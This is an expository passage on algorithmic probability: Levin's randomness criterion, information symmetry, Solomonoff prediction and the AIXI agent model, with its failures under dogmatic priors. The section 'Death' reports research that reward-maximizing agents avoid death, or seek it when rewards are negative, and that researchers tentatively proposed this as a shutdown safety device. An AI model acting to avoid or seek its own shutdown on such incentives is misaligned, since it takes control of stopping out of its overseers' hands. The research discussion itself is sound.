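Levin found an exact criterion soon after the survey and described it in his letters to Kolmogorov, which Bienvenu and colleagues published in translation. In the first letter, he suggests that the result might be useful to Kolmogorov on an upcoming oceanographic expedition.

Suppose we have seen the word x and want to test the hypothesis that it came from P. Levin's rule is to reject P with certainty m if

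P(x) < R(x)/2ᵐ.

If P is true, this happens with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. The proof uses the words that satisfy the inequality but have no shorter prefix that does. No two of them can begin the same sequence, so their weights under R add up to at most 1, and their probabilities under P add up to less than 2⁻ᵐ.

Levin's rule also rejects every sequence that a Martin-Löf test rejects. For each m, the sequences to which the universal P-test assigns at least m bits have total probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. We can therefore multiply P by 2ᵐ/m² on this set, replace it by zero elsewhere, and add up the results for all m. Up to a constant factor, the sum is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so R dominates it. Hence if the universal test assigns m bits to a sequence, Levin's rule assigns at least m − 2 log₂ m − C. He regarded this small loss as a necessary tradeoff for universality, since the same R works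 for every hypothesis.

For the first n digits of the alternating sequence, with n even, A(x) is 2 to the power −n/2 and L(x) is 2⁻ⁿ. Since R(x) ≥ A(x)/C, the ratio R(x)/L(x) is at least 2 to the power n/2, divided by C. Even if C were 2²⁰, the ratio would exceed a billion after 100 digits. Fair tosses would produce such a ratio with probability less than one in a billion, so the digits are strong evidence against a fair coin. The ratio R(x)/A(x) stays bounded, so they give no such evidence against A.

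In the second letter, Levin explains why plain complexity cannot be used to measure non-randomness even for finite words. If we choose a length at random from the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ and toss a fair coin that many times, each possible outcome x has probability about 2^(−(l(x) + 100)), but it also has a program of length l(x) + C. If we measured non-randomness by the difference between −log₂ P(x) and K(x), every outcome would look non-random by about 100 bits.

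Zvonkin and Levin had already remarked that, for any measure P, the ratio R(x)/P(x) stays bounded on the beginnings of P-almost every sequence. The new result was that, when P is computable, the ratio stays bounded on exactly the P-random sequences. Claus-Peter Schnorr, a German mathematician, published the first criterion of this type in May 1972, for the uniform measure and a version of monotone complexity. Levin proved essentially the same result in a 1973 article and noted that the proof also works for −log₂ R(x). A sequence is L-random exactly when the monotone complexity of its first n digits is n up to a constant, so the oscillations disappear. It is also L-random exactly when the prefix complexity of its first n digits never falls below n − C for some constant C. Chaitin proposed this last condition as a definition of randomness, and Schnorr, who refereed his 1975 paper, told him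 that it was equivalent to Martin-Löf's definition.

### Schnorr's objection

Schnorr came to the subject through notes of Martin-Löf's lectures in Erlangen and reintroduced Ville's gambling approach. He proved that a sequence is L-random exactly when no lower semicomputable martingale grows without bound on it. Martingales are related to R because 2ⁿR(x) is, up to a constant factor, the largest lower semicomputable capital that a gambler can have after n tosses if she may also discard money.

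But Schnorr thought this notion of randomness too strict. We can approximate these gamblers' capital only from below, so we cannot always compute their stakes. He preferred computable martingales, and proved that a Martin-Löf test rejects some sequences on which no computable martingale grows without bound.

Levin gave a reason to accept approximation from below in his first letter, though not in reply to Schnorr. To reject P, we need to know only that R(x) is large, and a lower bound is enough to show this. Schnorr's restriction also has the drawback that no computable martingale is universal, by the same kind of diagonal argument that rules out a universal computable measure.

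The dispute does not affect the alternating sequence. A gambler who bets all her money on 0 at each even position doubles it every second toss, and her capital is easy to compute.

### Information in one word about another

The last part of the survey turns from single words to pairs. Kolmogorov defined the quantity of information in y about x as

I(y : x) = K(x) − K(x|y),

the number of digits that knowing y saves in a program for x. Up to a constant, it is never negative, and a word contains K(x) bits of information about itself.

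In Claude Shannon's theory, one random variable contains as much information about a second as the second contains about the first. For individual words, the two amounts can differ by a logarithmic term. Zvonkin and Levin take a number n that has no program appreciably shorter than its own digits, and a word x of length n that is incompressible even when n is known. We can find n by counting the symbols in x, so I(x : n) is about log₂ n. But knowing n does not help us describe x, so I(n : x) is about zero. For n near a million, the difference is about 20 bits.

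The gap is never of a larger order than this, because Theorem 5.2 states that I(x : y) and I(y : x) differ by at most 12 log₂ K(x,y), up to a constant, where K(x,y) is the complexity of the pair. Levin proved the symmetry as an undergraduate and hoped that it would persuade Kolmogorov to become his adviser. When Levin finally got an appointment with him in 1967, Kolmogorov said he himself had just discovered that information is symmetric.

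The proof counts pairs. Let b = K(y) and c = K(x|y), and suppose that about 2ᵈ words y′ satisfy K(y′) ≤ b and K(x|y′) ≤ c. Given x, b and c, an algorithm can list these words, and y is among them, so K(y|x) is at most about d. Now consider all the words x′ that have at least as many such partners. There are fewer than about 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ pairs in total, so there are at most about 2 to the power b + c − d such words x′, and x is one of them. Therefore K(x) is at most about b + c − d. Adding the two bounds gives

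K(x) + K(y|x) ≤ K(y) + K(x|y),

up to the logarithmic cost of specifying b, c and d. Rearranged, this means that I(y : x) exceeds I(x : y) by at most a logarithmic term, and we can exchange x and y to get the reverse.

A logarithmic error is small compared with the complexity of a long word, but it need not be small compared with the information that two words share. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, Levin says such errors held up the development of a transparent theory. With prefix complexity, K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y) is symmetric, and computation applied to x cannot increase it by more than a constant. Levin writes, "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" Under Kolmogorov's original definition, computation can increase the shared information by more than a constant, even if it only cuts off half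 of a word.

In his 2012 article on semimeasures, Levin extends the idea to infinite sequences by testing the hypothesis that two sequences arose independently, each from the universal semimeasure. No single sequence is evidence against that semimeasure, so the pair can look non-random only if the two sequences are dependent.

### Complexity and entropy

Shannon's *entropy* measures the average information per symbol from a random source. If symbol k has probability q_k, the entropy is H = −Σ q_k log₂ q_k. Kolmogorov proved that a word of i symbols has complexity at most iH plus a term that is negligible compared with i, where q_k is now the frequency of symbol k in the word itself (Theorem 5.1). The bound holds because a program can specify the word by giving the number of times each symbol occurs and the word's position in an alphabetical list of all words with the same counts.

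The bound can be far from exact, because it depends only on frequencies. In the alternating sequence, a quarter of the digits are ones, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits per digit. Treating each pair of digits as one symbol gives the correct figure of 0.5 bits per digit, because 00 and 10 each have frequency 1/2 and the entropy is therefore one bit per pair.

For independent trials, the complexity per trial tends to the entropy H on every sequence that is random for the measure, not just on almost every sequence (Kolmogorov's Theorem 5.3). All words with the same symbol counts are equally probable in this case, and few of them have programs much shorter than the theorem requires. A test can therefore reject any sequence whose complexity per trial keeps falling below H.

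The mathematician J. T. Schwartz asked whether the same holds for *ergodic stationary processes*, whose statistical laws do not change with time and whose long-run frequencies are the same for almost every realization. Successive symbols of such a process may depend on one another, as the letters of a text do. Levin proved that the complexity per symbol tends to the entropy for almost every realization.

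In his dissertation, Levin gets the upper bound from Kolmogorov's theorem by cutting the sequence into long blocks and treating each as a symbol. The lower bound relies on R. By the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, −log₂ P(x) per symbol tends to H. Since R(x)/P(x) stays bounded for almost every realization, −log₂ R(x) per symbol cannot fall below H in the limit, and by Theorem 3.4 the complexity per symbol cannot either. This argument does not require P to be computable. If the process is not ergodic, the limit still exists but can differ between realizations.

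## Use in Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff presented four models for extrapolating a long sequence of symbols. In one of them, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine output it, and shorter inputs count for more. He offered "strong heuristic arguments" that three of the models were equivalent. Another model was a mixture of all computable measures. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that Solomonoff knew this mixture was not computable.

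Zvonkin and Levin exactly defined the semimeasure R and proved that it exists and dominates all others of its kind. Solomonoff's main result about prediction, published in 1978, follows from this domination alone.

We predict with R by taking R(xb)/R(x) as the probability that the digit b follows the word x. For example, R(0ⁿ) stays above a fixed positive number, so the predicted probability of a 1 after n zeros is, like R(0ⁿ1), typically 1/n up to logarithmic factors.

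### The convergence theorem

Let μ be the computable measure that generates the sequence, and choose C so that R(x) ≥ μ(x)/C for all words x. Then ln(μ(x)/R(x)) is at most ln C for every word x. The average of this logarithm over the words of length n, weighted by μ, is the *relative entropy* of μ to R at length n, so the relative entropy is at most ln C for every n.

Both μ(x) and R(x) are products of predictions for single digits. The logarithm turns these products into sums, so the relative entropy splits into n terms, one for each digit. Each term is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities μ and R assigned to the digit that occurred.

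Now suppose that at step t the measure μ predicts a 1 with probability p_t, and R predicts it with probability r_t. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected logarithm at that step is at least 2(p_t − r_t)². The inequality is usually stated for probabilities that add up to 1. If R's two predictions add up to less, the expected logarithm only gets larger. Adding up all the steps, we get

expected value of Σ (p_t − r_t)² ≤ (ln C)/2.

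For C = 64 the bound is about 2.1, so on average the two predictions differ by more than 0.1 at no more than about 208 digits of an infinite sequence. Since the sum is finite with probability 1, the differences tend to zero with probability 1.

Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, proved that the total prediction error is very unlikely to be far above its average. They measure the error at each step by the squared differences between the square roots of the predicted probabilities. The total error exceeds ln C + c with probability at most e^(−c/2). For C = 64 and c = 10, this means it exceeds 14.2 with probability below one percent.

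If μ gives probability 1 to a single computable sequence, we can count mistakes directly. Whenever R gives the correct next digit a probability of 1/2 or less, the weight of the word so far at least halves. For C = 64 the weight never falls below 1/64, so R makes at most six such mistakes.

Domination also limits how much worse R can perform than its competitors, whatever the source of the data. We can measure a predictor's loss as −log₂ p each time it gives probability p to the digit that occurs. Over a whole word x, R's losses add up to −log₂ R(x). R's total loss therefore exceeds that of any competing lower semicomputable semimeasure by at most log₂ C, which is six bits in our example.

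Advocates often present R as a formal version of Occam's razor, because words with short programs get a high weight. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the success of the predictions. The proofs require only domination, and the same class of semimeasures arises if we replace the fair coin with a measure under which short programs are not especially probable. This argument is right about convergence, but program length still affects the error bound. We can take C to be about 2 to the power of the prefix complexity of μ, so the bound on the total error grows in proportion to that complexity.

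### Random sequences that R predicts badly

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, and Hutter and Muchnik showed that some universal semimeasures fail to predict well on some random sequences. This might seem surprising, because Levin's criterion defines random sequences using R itself. A standard textbook contained an erroneous proof that R predicts well on all of them.

They construct a sequence α digit by digit. The n-th digit is 0 if R assigns the word formed by appending 0 a weight of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. R therefore never assigns the first n digits of α more than 2⁻ⁿ, so α is random for fair coin tosses. No algorithm computes α, but an algorithm can produce sequences that approach it from below in alphabetical order.

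Next they restrict the uniform measure to sequences that come before α in alphabetical order, which gives a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Wherever α has a 0, this semimeasure predicts the 0 with certainty, because any sequence that matches α up to that point and then has a 1 comes after α. A mixture of eight parts of this semimeasure and one part of R is again universal. But at a positive fraction of the digits of α, the mixture gives the next digit a probability of at least 2/3, when the correct value is 1/2.

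Hutter and Muchnik left open whether every universal semimeasure has this defect. They found a lower semicomputable semimeasure W whose predictions converge on every μ-random sequence for every computable measure μ. W is a mixture of measures and near-measures, which lose almost no weight up to some length and then drop to zero. It dominates every computable measure but not every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is not universal in Levin's sense.

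### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent, in 2000. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a *percept*, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted so that the sum stays finite.

The survey's semimeasures need one change to fit this setting. An environment ν now assigns a probability

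ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t)

to the percepts e₁…e_t, given that the agent takes the actions a₁…a_t. Later actions must not affect earlier percepts. For any choice of the next action, the weights of all possible next percepts add up to at most the weight of the percepts so far, as in an ordinary semimeasure. An algorithm can list all the lower semicomputable environments, and their weighted sum

ξ = Σ w_ν ν

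dominates each of them. Hutter takes the weight w_ν to be 2 to the power −K, where K is the prefix complexity of ν. AIXI chooses the actions that maximize expected reward under ξ.

The convergence proof carries over with the actions held fixed, so AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it does not in general learn the value of actions it never takes. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted, but an agent's choices determine which data it gets. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and another would always give 1. If the expected reward of the second action is low enough under the prior, AIXI never tries it and so never gets the evidence that would correct the prior.

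Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI does not come to act optimally in every computable environment, contrary to what researchers had conjectured. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) traces the failure to the choice of prior and gives added exploration as the remedy. One form of exploration is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one.

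### Putnam's objection

R is not computable, as Zvonkin and Levin warned, and its predictions R(xb)/R(x) are even harder to approximate. We can approximate R(xb) and R(x) from below, but when the estimate of R(x) rises, the quotient falls. The estimates of the quotient still converge, so the predictions are *limit computable*, but they may rise and fall before they settle. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that the predictions are not lower semicomputable.

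Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose an algorithm could approximate R's predictions from below. We write ones until the approximation puts the probability of another 1 above 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat. Each run of ones must end, because a finite word followed by ones forever is a computable sequence, on which R's predictions converge. The whole sequence is therefore computable. But R gives the wrong digit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

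In 1963 Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. He required a universal method of induction to detect every computable pattern and also be computable, and proved by a diagonal construction that no method can do both. Sterkenburg argues that requiring only lower semicomputability doesn't avoid the problem. The survey's class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains a universal element, R, but R's predictions are not lower semicomputable. Weakening the requirement again, to limit computability, doesn't help either, because Putnam's construction also works at that level if it can use the list of programs that halt.

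Solomonoff himself answered that algorithmic probability can serve as a "gold standard", which practical methods approximate by running programs for a limited time. Sterkenburg objects that every such approximation is computable, so it lacks the guarantee of convergence that made R attractive. He adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to R if we choose the universal machine to suit it.

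He also asks why, if we give up on computable predictions, we should not use the plain mixture of all computable measures, which also converges and loses no probability. One reason to prefer R is that we can at least approximate its weights from below. No algorithm can identify the programs that compute true measures, and Hutter and Muchnik conjecture that the plain mixture is not even limit computable. This advantage of R does not answer Putnam, because a forecaster cannot wait for a limit before issuing a prediction.

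### The choice of universal machine

For prediction, changing the machine changes the constant C, which has a limited but potentially large effect on the error bound. If every program on the new machine is longer than m digits, the predictor is not guaranteed to make fewer than m mistakes, even on a very simple sequence. When the data come from a computable source, the predictions of any two universal semimeasures converge to each other with probability 1. Sterkenburg notes that without this assumption, for each pair there are sequences on which the predictions never converge.

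Leike and Hutter show that the choice of universal machine matters much more for an agent. They first consider an AIXI agent that maximizes reward over only its first m steps. Their machine starts by reading m random digits, then flips each of the agent's first m actions whose corresponding digit is 1. The environment responds to the resulting actions, which are uniformly random whatever the agent does, so every course of action has the same expected reward. They concede that this machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of m digits or fewer.

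Their *dogmatic prior* does not need a limited lifetime. Take any computable policy π, such as always choosing the same action. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but pays zero reward for ever after the first deviation. Now mix the two:

ξ′ = ν/2 + ξ/200.

As long as the agent follows π, the two parts predict the same percepts, so no evidence can change their relative weights. The agent gives ν a probability of 100/101. If rewards and the scaled total value both lie between 0 and 1, deviating from π is worth at most 1/101. AIXI therefore follows π as long as π's expected value is more than 1/100.

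The mixture ξ′ is still universal because it is at least ξ/200. For a pure predictor, this factor of 200 raises the bound on the total expected squared error by (ln 200)/2, or about 2.6. The same factor can make AIXI follow a useless policy indefinitely.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory relative to the choice of machine. They also prove that every policy is *Pareto optimal* in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore does not distinguish it from any other agent. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior under which AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, takes no action at all.

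One could rule out such priors by requiring the universal machine to be natural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Extra exploration is a more practical remedy, because an agent that sometimes deviates from π learns that the predicted punishment does not come.

### Normalizing the missing probability

R loses some weight because outputs may stop, and anyone who uses R to predict or act has to decide how to handle the loss. Leike and Hutter regard semimeasures as primarily a technical trick and say that their results don't depend on the interpretation, but some other results do.

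Solomonoff proposed to rescale the predictions after every word so that they add up to 1. The probability of b after x becomes

R(xb)/(R(x0) + R(x1)).

In the earlier example of a process that reads two tosses, the unscaled predictions after a 0 are (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 for each digit, and normalization raises both to 1/2. The normalized R is never smaller than R, so the convergence theorem still holds. However, the normalized R is only limit computable, because any universal semimeasure that we can approximate from below must lose some weight.

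### Death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the environment returns no percept, the agent can take no further action. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent behaves as if death were a permanent state with reward zero.

Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change which actions are best, but here it can, because the implicit reward for death stays at zero. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since death is then the worst outcome, but seeks it if all rewards are negative. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would have a reason to shut itself down once it became capable enough. They acknowledge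 that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from experience, but it only experiences survival. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 1/10 at every step. After 20 steps, AIXI's belief in this environment has been multiplied by 0.9²⁰, or about 1/8, relative to its belief in a safe environment with the same percepts. Martin and colleagues prove that in a computable environment, the estimated risk on the path AIXI takes tends to zero, whatever the true risk is. AIXI may still expect to die from an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff.

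Sterkenburg finds such readings hard to reconcile with the claim that sequence prediction covers every problem of induction. If the sequence might end, we could encode that possibility in its digits.

### Ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability measures, each of which distributes the missing weight among the possible continuations. In the example with two tosses, the weight of 00 can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2, so the probability of another 0 after the first ranges from 1/3 to 2/3.

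Wyeth and Hutter choose actions using the *Choquet integral*, which here equals the lowest expected value over all the measures in the set. If rewards are never negative and a reward of zero is always possible, the worst continuation gives zero reward from then on, so the result is the same as under the death reading.

The two readings can rank policies differently when zero is not a possible reward. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between actions 1 and 2 at every step and receives a reward equal to the number it chose. Action 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a discount weight of 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing 1 has value 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing 2 has value 2/3. If it means ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, which adds 2/3 and brings the value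 to 4/3.

Wyeth and Hutter also generalize the sum of rewards to a utility function on histories. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that events far enough in the future make little difference. If the function is also nonnegative and lower semicomputable, the optimal value is lower semicomputable under the ignorance reading. Under the death reading it may not be, for instance when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.
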